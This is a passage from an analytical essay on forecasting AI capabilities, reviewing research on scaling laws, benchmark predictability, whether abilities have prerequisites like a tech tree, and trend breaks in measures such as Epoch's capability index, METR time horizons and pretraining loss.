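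According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls as models get larger but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to derive a scaling law for developers who are running out of new text. In this law, model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn.

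If something like this theory is right, smooth loss curves are poor evidence that abilities improve smoothly. Loss weights each skill by how often it comes up in ordinary text, not how much it matters. A skill needed for one token in a hundred million would hardly change the loss, even if it let a model find a flaw in a bank's software. The theory doesn't support the tech tree either, because it holds that models learn skills in order of usefulness and that no skill is a prerequisite for another.

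### Can developers predict benchmark scores?

A developer planning a training run wants to know what the model will be able to do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why this is hard to predict for multiple-choice tests, by following five families of models through each step in calculating a score.

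Scores on multiple-choice questions become harder to predict from training compute at each step of their calculation. On a science exam called ARC-Challenge, the log probability that a model gives to the correct answer has a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Once the correct answer is compared with the other options, the correlation is that high for only about 40% of the questions. Marking the answer right or wrong lowers this share further.

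To predict a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3 and the most tempting wrong one 0.2, and a larger model gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The larger model assigns the correct option a higher probability than the small one did, but gets the question wrong. The Brier score, the smooth measure that made LaMDA's jumps disappear, doesn't solve this problem, so it doesn't necessarily make scores on individual questions predictable.

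Averages over a whole benchmark are easier. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula linking accuracy $Q$ to training compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled $Q$ so that guessing counts as zero. Their formula has the same mathematical form as the 2023 theory of exact-match scores, but it uses compute instead of model size, and $A$ accounts for the length of the answer. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, the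 English school mathematics problems that Du and colleagues had used.

Those forecasts are good, but they cover models built the same way from the same data. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because those results were too noisy. So the method predicts how an ability will grow after it appears, but not when it will first appear, which is the date a tech tree is supposed to show.

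Developers also differ in how well they train models after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score that the best-trained models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 7,000 models and defines "best" as the 98th percentile. On each of six benchmarks, this score follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. With $10^{24}$ operations, it is about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

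Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to earlier models held for models released in the following months, within the same range of compute. On four of the six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. New models beat scores that had recently been close to the limit, with no more pretraining compute than their predecessors.

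## Do AI abilities have prerequisites that fix their order?

On a tech tree, an arrow from memory to planning means that AI won't plan well until someone solves memory. Arrows like this would help forecasters predict when an ability will first appear, which they can't do by fitting curves to benchmark scores. Researchers have been trying to draw these arrows for years, and more recently they have looked for them in test scores and training runs.

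### Maps of the route to human-level AI

In 2009, 13 researchers who specialized in human-level AI held a workshop to agree on a roadmap. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that the researchers agreed on very little, because they tended to favor routes that matched their own research. They ended up with seven milestones on a grid whose axes came from Jean Piaget's and Lev Vygotsky's theories of child development. Preschool learning was fairly low on the grid, and reading comprehension and school learning were higher up. The Wozniak test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, was near the top, and the ability to do ordinary human jobs was above it. The organizers later compared human-level AI to a mountain with many routes up, where it is hard to identify the easiest route from below.

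By 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that AI's success at video games had arguably overtaken 44% of the grid, and that language models had pushed the figure above half. They warned against reading these figures as the share of total progress made. AI systems also hadn't moved through the grid the way children do, since the systems that were best at reading had never been through anything like preschool.

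The grid also had no arrows. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to add them. Their aim was to get early warnings of major changes, like the canaries that coal miners used to detect bad air. Their method starts with an event, such as AI becoming able to manipulate elections cheaply. Researchers ask experts what stands in the way and turn each obstacle into a milestone. A group of experts then discusses which milestones depend on which and draws the arrows, voting if necessary. A canary is a milestone that has many arrows leading out of it or lies on the only path to something important.

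At a minimum, an arrow from A to B on such a map means progress on A allows further progress on B. The mapmakers can also choose a stronger meaning, that B is impossible without A. A warning system needs the stronger meaning if people are going to feel reassured when they see no early warning signs.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts in fields from computer science to neuroscience, but the two researchers drew the arrows themselves and called the result far from definitive. One chain ran from handling abstract concepts to reasoning about things nobody can see, and from there to reasoning about cause and effect. They suggested three canaries:

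- representing things as separate, abstract parts that a system can recombine (including "variable binding", or keeping track of which value belongs to which variable), which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it knew
- recognizing unobservable things, such as numbers and intentions

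Language models have since become good at writing and mathematics without anyone first announcing that variable binding had been solved. Perhaps the models learned some form of it during pretraining. If so, variable binding might be a prerequisite for these abilities, but it couldn't have served as an early sign of them, because both came out of the same training runs. Developers have also partly worked around the lack of flexible memory by letting models write notes and read them later.

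The election example turned out similarly. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that poor conversation held back social media bots, and named sentiment analysis (detecting the emotion in a text) as a possible canary. General language models made convincing conversation possible, and they improved at sentiment analysis, translation and small talk at the same time.

### One general factor

AI models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others too. If developers were climbing separate branches of a tree, a model that was good at coding might well be bad at science. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was not much higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for benchmarks in different ones (0.68).

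Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and summarized it with a "general factor". One way to find this factor is to look for the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test takers. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the share it captures is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor captured 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, as it would if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.875. The share is lower in other collections, at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and about 66% in an earlier analysis of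 591 models that Krakauer cites. For humans, the share is typically 40–60%.

These results fit a single scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they don't rule out prerequisites. If abilities formed a strict ladder, with each one requiring the one below, the highest ability a model had reached would predict its result on every test, so one number would describe it completely. A strict ladder would therefore produce a strong general factor, though such a factor is evidence against long, separate branches.

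We would also see this pattern if no ability depended on any other and larger models were better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns built the effect of size into the statistical model. Release dates cause a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

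There are some signs of branching underneath. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six possible structures on results from more than 4,000 models and chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that as models grow, gains on one benchmark can coincide with losses on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance, that seems to reflect being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. Krakauer found that the general factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be chance.

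### Looking for arrows in test scores

Correlations can't show which ability depends on which. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues tried to work out these dependencies from the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks (*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025). Their main idea was to compare models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base model. Such models share the base model's size and pretraining, so neither can explain the differences between them.

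Jin and colleagues assume that a few hidden abilities produce the scores and that these abilities affect one another. If $z_i$ is a model's level of ability $i$, then

$$z_i = \sum_{j \to i} w_{ji}\, z_j + \epsilon_i$$

The sum covers every ability $j$ with an arrow into $i$, the weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of that arrow, and $\epsilon_i$ stands for everything else that affects ability $i$. The weights $w_{ji}$ can differ between families. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the hidden abilities, and the weights in that sum have to be the same for every family.

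A standard statistical method first separates each family's scores into independent influences, the $\epsilon_i$. The researchers then search for an ordering of the influences that lets one recipe fit all the families. With four base models from the Llama and Qwen series, they got a good fit with three abilities in a chain. The first tracked tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the second a test of following instructions, and the third hard mathematics problems.

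Jin and colleagues then tested whether improving instruction-following also improves mathematics. They fine-tuned three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on the hard mathematics problems went up. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed one ability and measured the other. But they suspect that some of the improvement wasn't mathematical. A model can solve a problem and still lose credit for presenting the answer in the wrong form, so better instruction-following may just reveal mathematics that the model could already do.

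The evidence for the other arrow is weaker. Adding two smaller base models turned the top ability into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, although the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. The method also can't detect two abilities helping each other, because it doesn't allow loops.

Even if both arrows are right, they don't represent unlocks. The equation is linear, so half the improvement in following instructions brings half the benefit in mathematics. Jin and colleagues assumed linearity rather than discovering it, so their hierarchy can't be evidence for thresholds.

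### Do models learn simple skills first?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for prerequisites during pretraining. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain them together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines putting a verb in its "-ing" form with writing a word in capitals. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested saved copies of each model about every 20 billion tokens of training and recorded when the model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

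Models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks requiring knowledge, such as translation, and then the harder and composite tasks. The correlation between a model trained largely on code and one trained mainly on ordinary language was 0.87. The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

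In 54 of the 76 composite cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. All three involved picking out a word's first letter, so that task may be odd. Still, a strict tech tree would allow no exceptions, and 29% of the cases were exceptions.

The 54 cases that fit the tree are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model gets each of two parts right 85% of the time, independently. It will get the composite right about 72% of the time, so with a cutoff of 80% it passes both parts and fails the composite. The composite would therefore tend to appear later than its parts even if learning them didn't help the model learn it.

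The order of steps in a task can also differ from the order in which a model learns the abilities it needs for them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) draws a task as a graph in which an arrow means that one step needs another's output. This order can be strict, since nobody can add up a bill before reading the prices. But a model could learn to add before it learned to read a bill, or the other way around.

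A better test of dependence is to train on one skill and see whether another becomes easier to learn. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Mayee Chen and colleagues, who draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. They use these arrows to choose training data for a target skill. Under this definition, dependence is a matter of degree, and a developer can skip A by using more data on B.

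*SkillGraph* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that learn by reinforcement while using a library of skills connected by arrows. Deleting the prerequisite arrows but keeping the other connections lowered scores by 5.6 points to 87.5 in one test environment and by 9 points to 82.5 in the other. So the prerequisite arrows were useful, but the agents still did fairly well without them. However, the experiment removed only the information about prerequisites, not the skills themselves.

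The closest thing to a hard prerequisite in training comes from reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model couldn't start learning when it got credit only for complete solutions. Partial credit got it started, but other methods could have done so too.

### Routes that nobody drew

Chess was once a popular milestone for AI because it seemed to require thought. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, with no general reasoning ability. General reasoning was therefore not a prerequisite for chess, and it did not follow soon after chess either. The two go together to some extent in humans because people can't search millions of positions and have to rely on reasoning instead.

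Bar exams are misleading as tests of AI for a similar reason. A person who passes one can usually also remember a client's case and notice when an argument makes no sense. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam after training on a vast amount of text, but it still invented facts and lost track of long tasks.

Uneven abilities like this are still common. Leading models can prove new theorems, but robots still struggle with housework that most teenagers can do. Kearns cites research in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or paraphrasing a question, drastically shifted models' scores. A child who can solve a problem rarely fails it when only the names change. If solving a problem were a single node that a model either had or lacked, such changes shouldn't affect its scores this much.

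The order in which humans learn abilities is a poor guide to the order in which AI systems learn them. Evolution has given us a head start in perception, movement and understanding other people. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, whose work Gruetzemacher and Paradice discuss, include an infant's basic grasp of objects and of other minds in what they call "start-up software". These abilities seem simple because we acquire them without effort, but a network that starts from random numbers has to learn them from data. Text contains a lot of advanced mathematics but very little about how to pick up a cup, because everyone already knows how.

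Children also have limited time and attention, so schools teach subjects in an order. In 2016, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed teaching machines in an order too, in a simulated "kindergarten" where a scripted teacher would start with basic communication. Language models instead learned from children's stories and physics papers mixed together. Liu and colleagues found that these models still learn in a fairly regular order. That order probably depends on how common and complicated each pattern is in the text, and little on what a child would find easy.

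Researchers still model the order of AI skills on child development, sometimes using AI to identify the prerequisites. *CurLL* (2025) arranges skills by stages of childhood and has a language model rate how strongly each skill depends on others, from 1 to 5. Some of the resulting prerequisites are plainly wrong. For example, an English skill from the second stage is listed as a prerequisite for a science skill from the first.

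### Hard and soft prerequisites

Suppose that developing ability B costs $c_B$ from scratch and $c_{B|A}$ for a developer who already has A. If A is a hard prerequisite, B is impossible without it, and $c_B$ is infinite. If A is a soft prerequisite, it only makes B cheaper:

$$c_{B|A} < c_B < \infty$$

A developer who wants only B should develop A first if $c_A + c_{B|A} < c_B$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of developing each alone and $c_{B|A}$ is the cost of B for a developer who already has A. Suppose A costs \$30 million, and B costs \$100 million alone or \$50 million with A. Developing A first saves \$20 million, so most developers will do it, and A will look in hindsight like a prerequisite. But a rich developer in a hurry can skip A, and if A cost \$60 million, every developer who wants only B should skip it.

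Clear examples of hard prerequisites are mostly physical. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 8,000 years on one chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, and about three months on 30,000 of them. Whatever training data a developer chooses, they can't finish the run within a year without many chips. But the developer needs a quantity of computing power, and the quantity needed for a given result falls as methods improve. Other hard prerequisites hold by definition, as when one milestone includes another.

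The evidence points mainly to soft prerequisites between abilities, where one ability helps with another but isn't strictly required. Better instruction-following raises mathematics scores, practice on one skill can reduce the data needed for another, and abilities that combine others usually appear after their parts, though there are many exceptions. Some soft prerequisites may save so much effort that they are necessary in practice, like the full adder in Arthur and Polak's circuits. Observers usually can't tell whether a practical alternative existed, because they see only the route that developers took.

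This makes the arrival of a canary more reliable evidence than its absence. If a soft prerequisite arrives, the ability it supports has become easier to achieve and is probably closer, but the ability may still come by another route if the prerequisite hasn't arrived. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low bar for calling something a canary, because false alarms do less harm than missed warnings. A low bar helps with milestones already identified, but it would not have helped someone who was waiting for general reasoning before expecting a machine to win at chess.

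## Has AI progress over time been smooth, or broken by jumps?

If AI progress followed a tech tree, each new ability would arrive all at once, and a chart of ability against time would look like a staircase. Researchers' charts do contain breaks, but most of these breaks look more like changes in slope than like stairs.

Forecasters distinguish discontinuities from trend breaks. A discontinuity is a jump above the past trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If an index has been gaining 6 points a year and a new model scores 12 points above the trend, that is a two-year discontinuity. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. Tech trees explain discontinuities naturally, but they explain trend breaks only if some of their steps also make later research faster.

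### Two lines instead of one

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration since 2023 in four measures of AI ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index for WeirdML. The WeirdML benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third was a line that could change slope once. The other five bent upward, some only slightly. One of these five, a hyperbola, bent so sharply that it reaches infinity at a finite date.

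More flexible curves nearly always fit old data better, so the researchers compared the curves' errors on newer data. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how badly it predicted the scores of models released in the next six months. They repeated this test through the rest of the data, adding one model to the fit each time. They also tried four ways of choosing which models to include, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

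The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. But for any single measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the test can't rule out a gradual acceleration.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit it best. Perhaps developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

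A later update by Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. If we draw a straight line through each group's published scores, the lines are about 5 points apart in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That jump equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, the steeper slope had added about 14 points more than the old slope would have, nearly three times as much as the jump.

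Even this jump is not clear-cut. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini, the first model on the new line, runs from 133 to 138, and the bottom of that range is almost on the old line. The old line isn't very straight either. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best score was 126.5. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, nearly the pace of reasoning models.

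One possible reason is that the two groups were never fully separate. Within a few months, developers started using more reinforcement learning, using more computing power for each answer and having models write out their reasoning. Some of these changes could have improved ordinary models too. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and the acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. If a single unlock had caused both, the dates should be closer together.

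### Longer tasks, faster

The time horizon shows a similar acceleration. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI listed METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column gives the average doubling time since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 |
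| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3× a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes an early 2026 update that found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly 10× a year. It appears from the table that the pace was also fast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so progress may have slowed in 2023 and then sped up, rather than left a steady path in 2024.

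These estimates depend on how long METR thinks each task takes a skilled person, which is often uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would lengthen them by 28–47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, which could happen if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

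The speedup could also be temporary. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong comment from before most of these gains, suggests that developers were quickly raising the compute for reinforcement learning to match the amount used for pretraining. After that, it could grow only as fast as their total budgets. If reinforcement learning caught up soon, the speedup would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

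The fast trend has lasted longer than that. If o1's 40 minutes had kept doubling every seven months, the horizon would have been 2 hours and 40 minutes in February 2026. It was actually 12 hours, a level the seven-month trend would have reached about 15 months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

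### S-curves that add up to an exponential

All of Epoch AI's smoothly bending curves bent upward, so none could represent a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first, passes an inflection point halfway up and then levels off. They used METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

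They also proposed a reason why progress might look exponential and then stop. In their model, the time horizon $h$ of a system released on date $d$ is a product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the quality of the base model, $r$ is the quality of its reasoning (zero if it isn't a reasoning model), and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. If $b$ and $r$ are both S-curves, reasoning can start improving rapidly just as base models level off. The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024, for base models and June 6, 2026, for reasoning.

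To see why a product of S-curves can look exponential, take a simplified version with $k$ technologies whose inflection points are a time $\alpha$ apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \frac{d \ln f}{dx} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\big]$$

The second expression is the growth rate of the total. Each term is close to 1 before its technology's inflection point and close to 0 after it, so the growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet matured. With four technologies, it starts near 4 and falls through 3, 2 and 1 to 0. To keep growth exponential, researchers have to find new technologies as fast as the old ones level off. Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's forecast as assuming that breakthroughs will continue.

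This model is probably the best way to reconcile a tech tree with a smooth trend. Every breakthrough could be a separate node, and the chart would still be close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. However, growth can only slow down in the simplified version, whereas the growth in METR's time horizons sped up. The fitted version allows growth to speed up because the reasoning curve can be steeper than the base-model curve.

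Ge and colleagues compared how closely different curves matched the 15 horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Product of two S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 |

These numbers are little help in choosing which forecast to believe. They measure the fit to the same AI models that the researchers used to fit the curves, and the products have more adjustable constants than METR's line. The errors are also in raw time, so the few longest horizons account for almost all of the total. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimizing this error, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm and the product models were fitted to success rates on tasks. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and say they only wanted to show that a plateau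 was plausible.

Newer measurements quickly ruled out the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point with a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling should be no more than about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, reached twelve hours. METR had revised its measurements between the two releases, so the comparison is rough, but the revision is unlikely to account for a factor of two. The old exponential was also too low, since three hours in August 2025 would have grown to only about five and a half by February.

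The product of two S-curves is harder to test. It stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The ECI record did barely move that summer, from 161.7 in late April to 162.5 in early August, but it had stalled before, gaining only 0.3 points between August and October 2025. In November, METR found rapid improvement, and roughly doubled progress at Anthropic, which doesn't look like a plateau. Defenders of the model could reply that another breakthrough had arrived and add a third S-curve. Unless someone says in advance what counts as a breakthrough, the model can fit almost any result.

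### The break in pretraining loss

The sharpest break so far is in pretraining loss, which showed little change when reasoning models arrived. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

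The typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year, then began rising at about 17% a year. At the new rate, the models needed less than seven months to match the previous four years of improvement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

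Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, as part of a discussion with OpenAI about using loss to limit the pace of development. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

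In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that a flat period followed by a steep one reflects OpenAI falling behind on pretraining and then catching up. OpenAI was widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then did a few larger runs with computing power it had already built up.

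Simple arithmetic shows how large a break this could produce. Suppose that loss would normally fall at a steady rate $s$, but a developer makes no progress for $T$ years and then catches up completely over $\tau$ years. During the catch-up, the slope is

$$s \cdot \frac{T + \tau}{\tau}$$

If progress stalls for two years and then catches up in six months, the slope during the catch-up is five times the normal rate. The increase from the slope during the stall is even larger, so a sevenfold break doesn't require any change in how fast the field makes discoveries.

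The main alternative explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up pretraining research. If OpenAI was catching up, loss should return to its normal rate of decline, whereas AI assistance should keep the decline steep or make it steeper. There is less than a year of data since the break, which is too little to decide between them. Anthropic hadn't stalled and shows a weaker break, which makes a field-wide discovery a less convincing explanation and favors delayed scaling as the main cause at OpenAI. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall somewhat faster, which a stall at OpenAI can't explain.

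### Why the indices didn't break too

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. This is less surprising given that the reverse happened in 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o.

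Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A developer could therefore make a large advance in reinforcement learning that wouldn't show up in pretraining loss.

On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation along these lines for 2026. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ both in their base loss and in how effectively they use additional output, such as written reasoning. The capability indices reflect both, because models can write a lot before answering, and the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

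Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index gained 14 points a year both before and after February 2026. Before then, lower loss contributed 1 point a year and better use of output contributed 13. Afterwards, each contributed 7. The contribution from lower loss would have grown sevenfold while the index kept rising at the same rate.

This requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other sped up. The timing need not be a coincidence, because the two compete for the same chips and researchers. If OpenAI moved resources from reinforcement learning to pretraining, that could slow progress from the first and speed up progress from the second. No published evidence shows that OpenAI did this, and METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note.

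### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

The trend of the best models can also hide differences between companies. An entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which a pseudonymous blogger wrote after METR's report on Anthropic, splits the ECI trend by developer. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Its models began improving faster, overtook the others and set the records for a while, so the industry's trend became nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress didn't accelerate until late 2025, when it also sped up by a factor of about two and Anthropic took the lead.

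We can check this roughly against Epoch AI's published scores by drawing a line between two models for each period:

| Developer | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 (119.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 12 |
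| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22 |

The dates match the blogger's account, but the size of OpenAI's speedup is very uncertain. Starting from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9, raises OpenAI's early rate from 2 points a year to 6. Anthropic's progress was also uneven. It gained 15 points in the year to February 2025 and only 5 in the next seven months.

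The timing matters because people attribute OpenAI's break to reinforcement learning for reasoning, but Anthropic's to AI agents that help with research. But nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's break may just be the same change in training arriving later, because each company's rate of improvement doubled only once. If agents had added a second doubling on top of the first, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. On a tech tree, nostalgebraist's account would be two players completing the same step a year or so apart.

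Anthropic was already selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the argument has to be that Anthropic had the method by then but scaled it up late. That is plausible, but it means the step wasn't an unlock in the strict sense, because having the method didn't by itself produce the speedup.

METR had much better access to the evidence, and it guessed that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up, which rules out faster compute growth as an explanation. This doesn't directly answer nostalgebraist, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the same rate.

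Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson notes that METR thought non-AI factors had probably contributed in late 2025, which is when nostalgebraist thinks the break happened. One Anthropic researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor.

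It seems most likely that improved training methods started the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI assistance became more important during 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay reaches a similar view after redrawing METR's chart of Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points well. By dprkay's best guess, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

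If the jump is real, Mythos Preview is the closest thing to an unlock in Anthropic's record. But it's hard to be sure with so few models and such wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise.

### What the proofs of autumn 2026 add

AI mathematics in late 2026 looked like a jump. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had posted manuscripts a month earlier that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

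These proofs show that AI had reached a very high level by the time they were produced, but not whether it got there suddenly or gradually.

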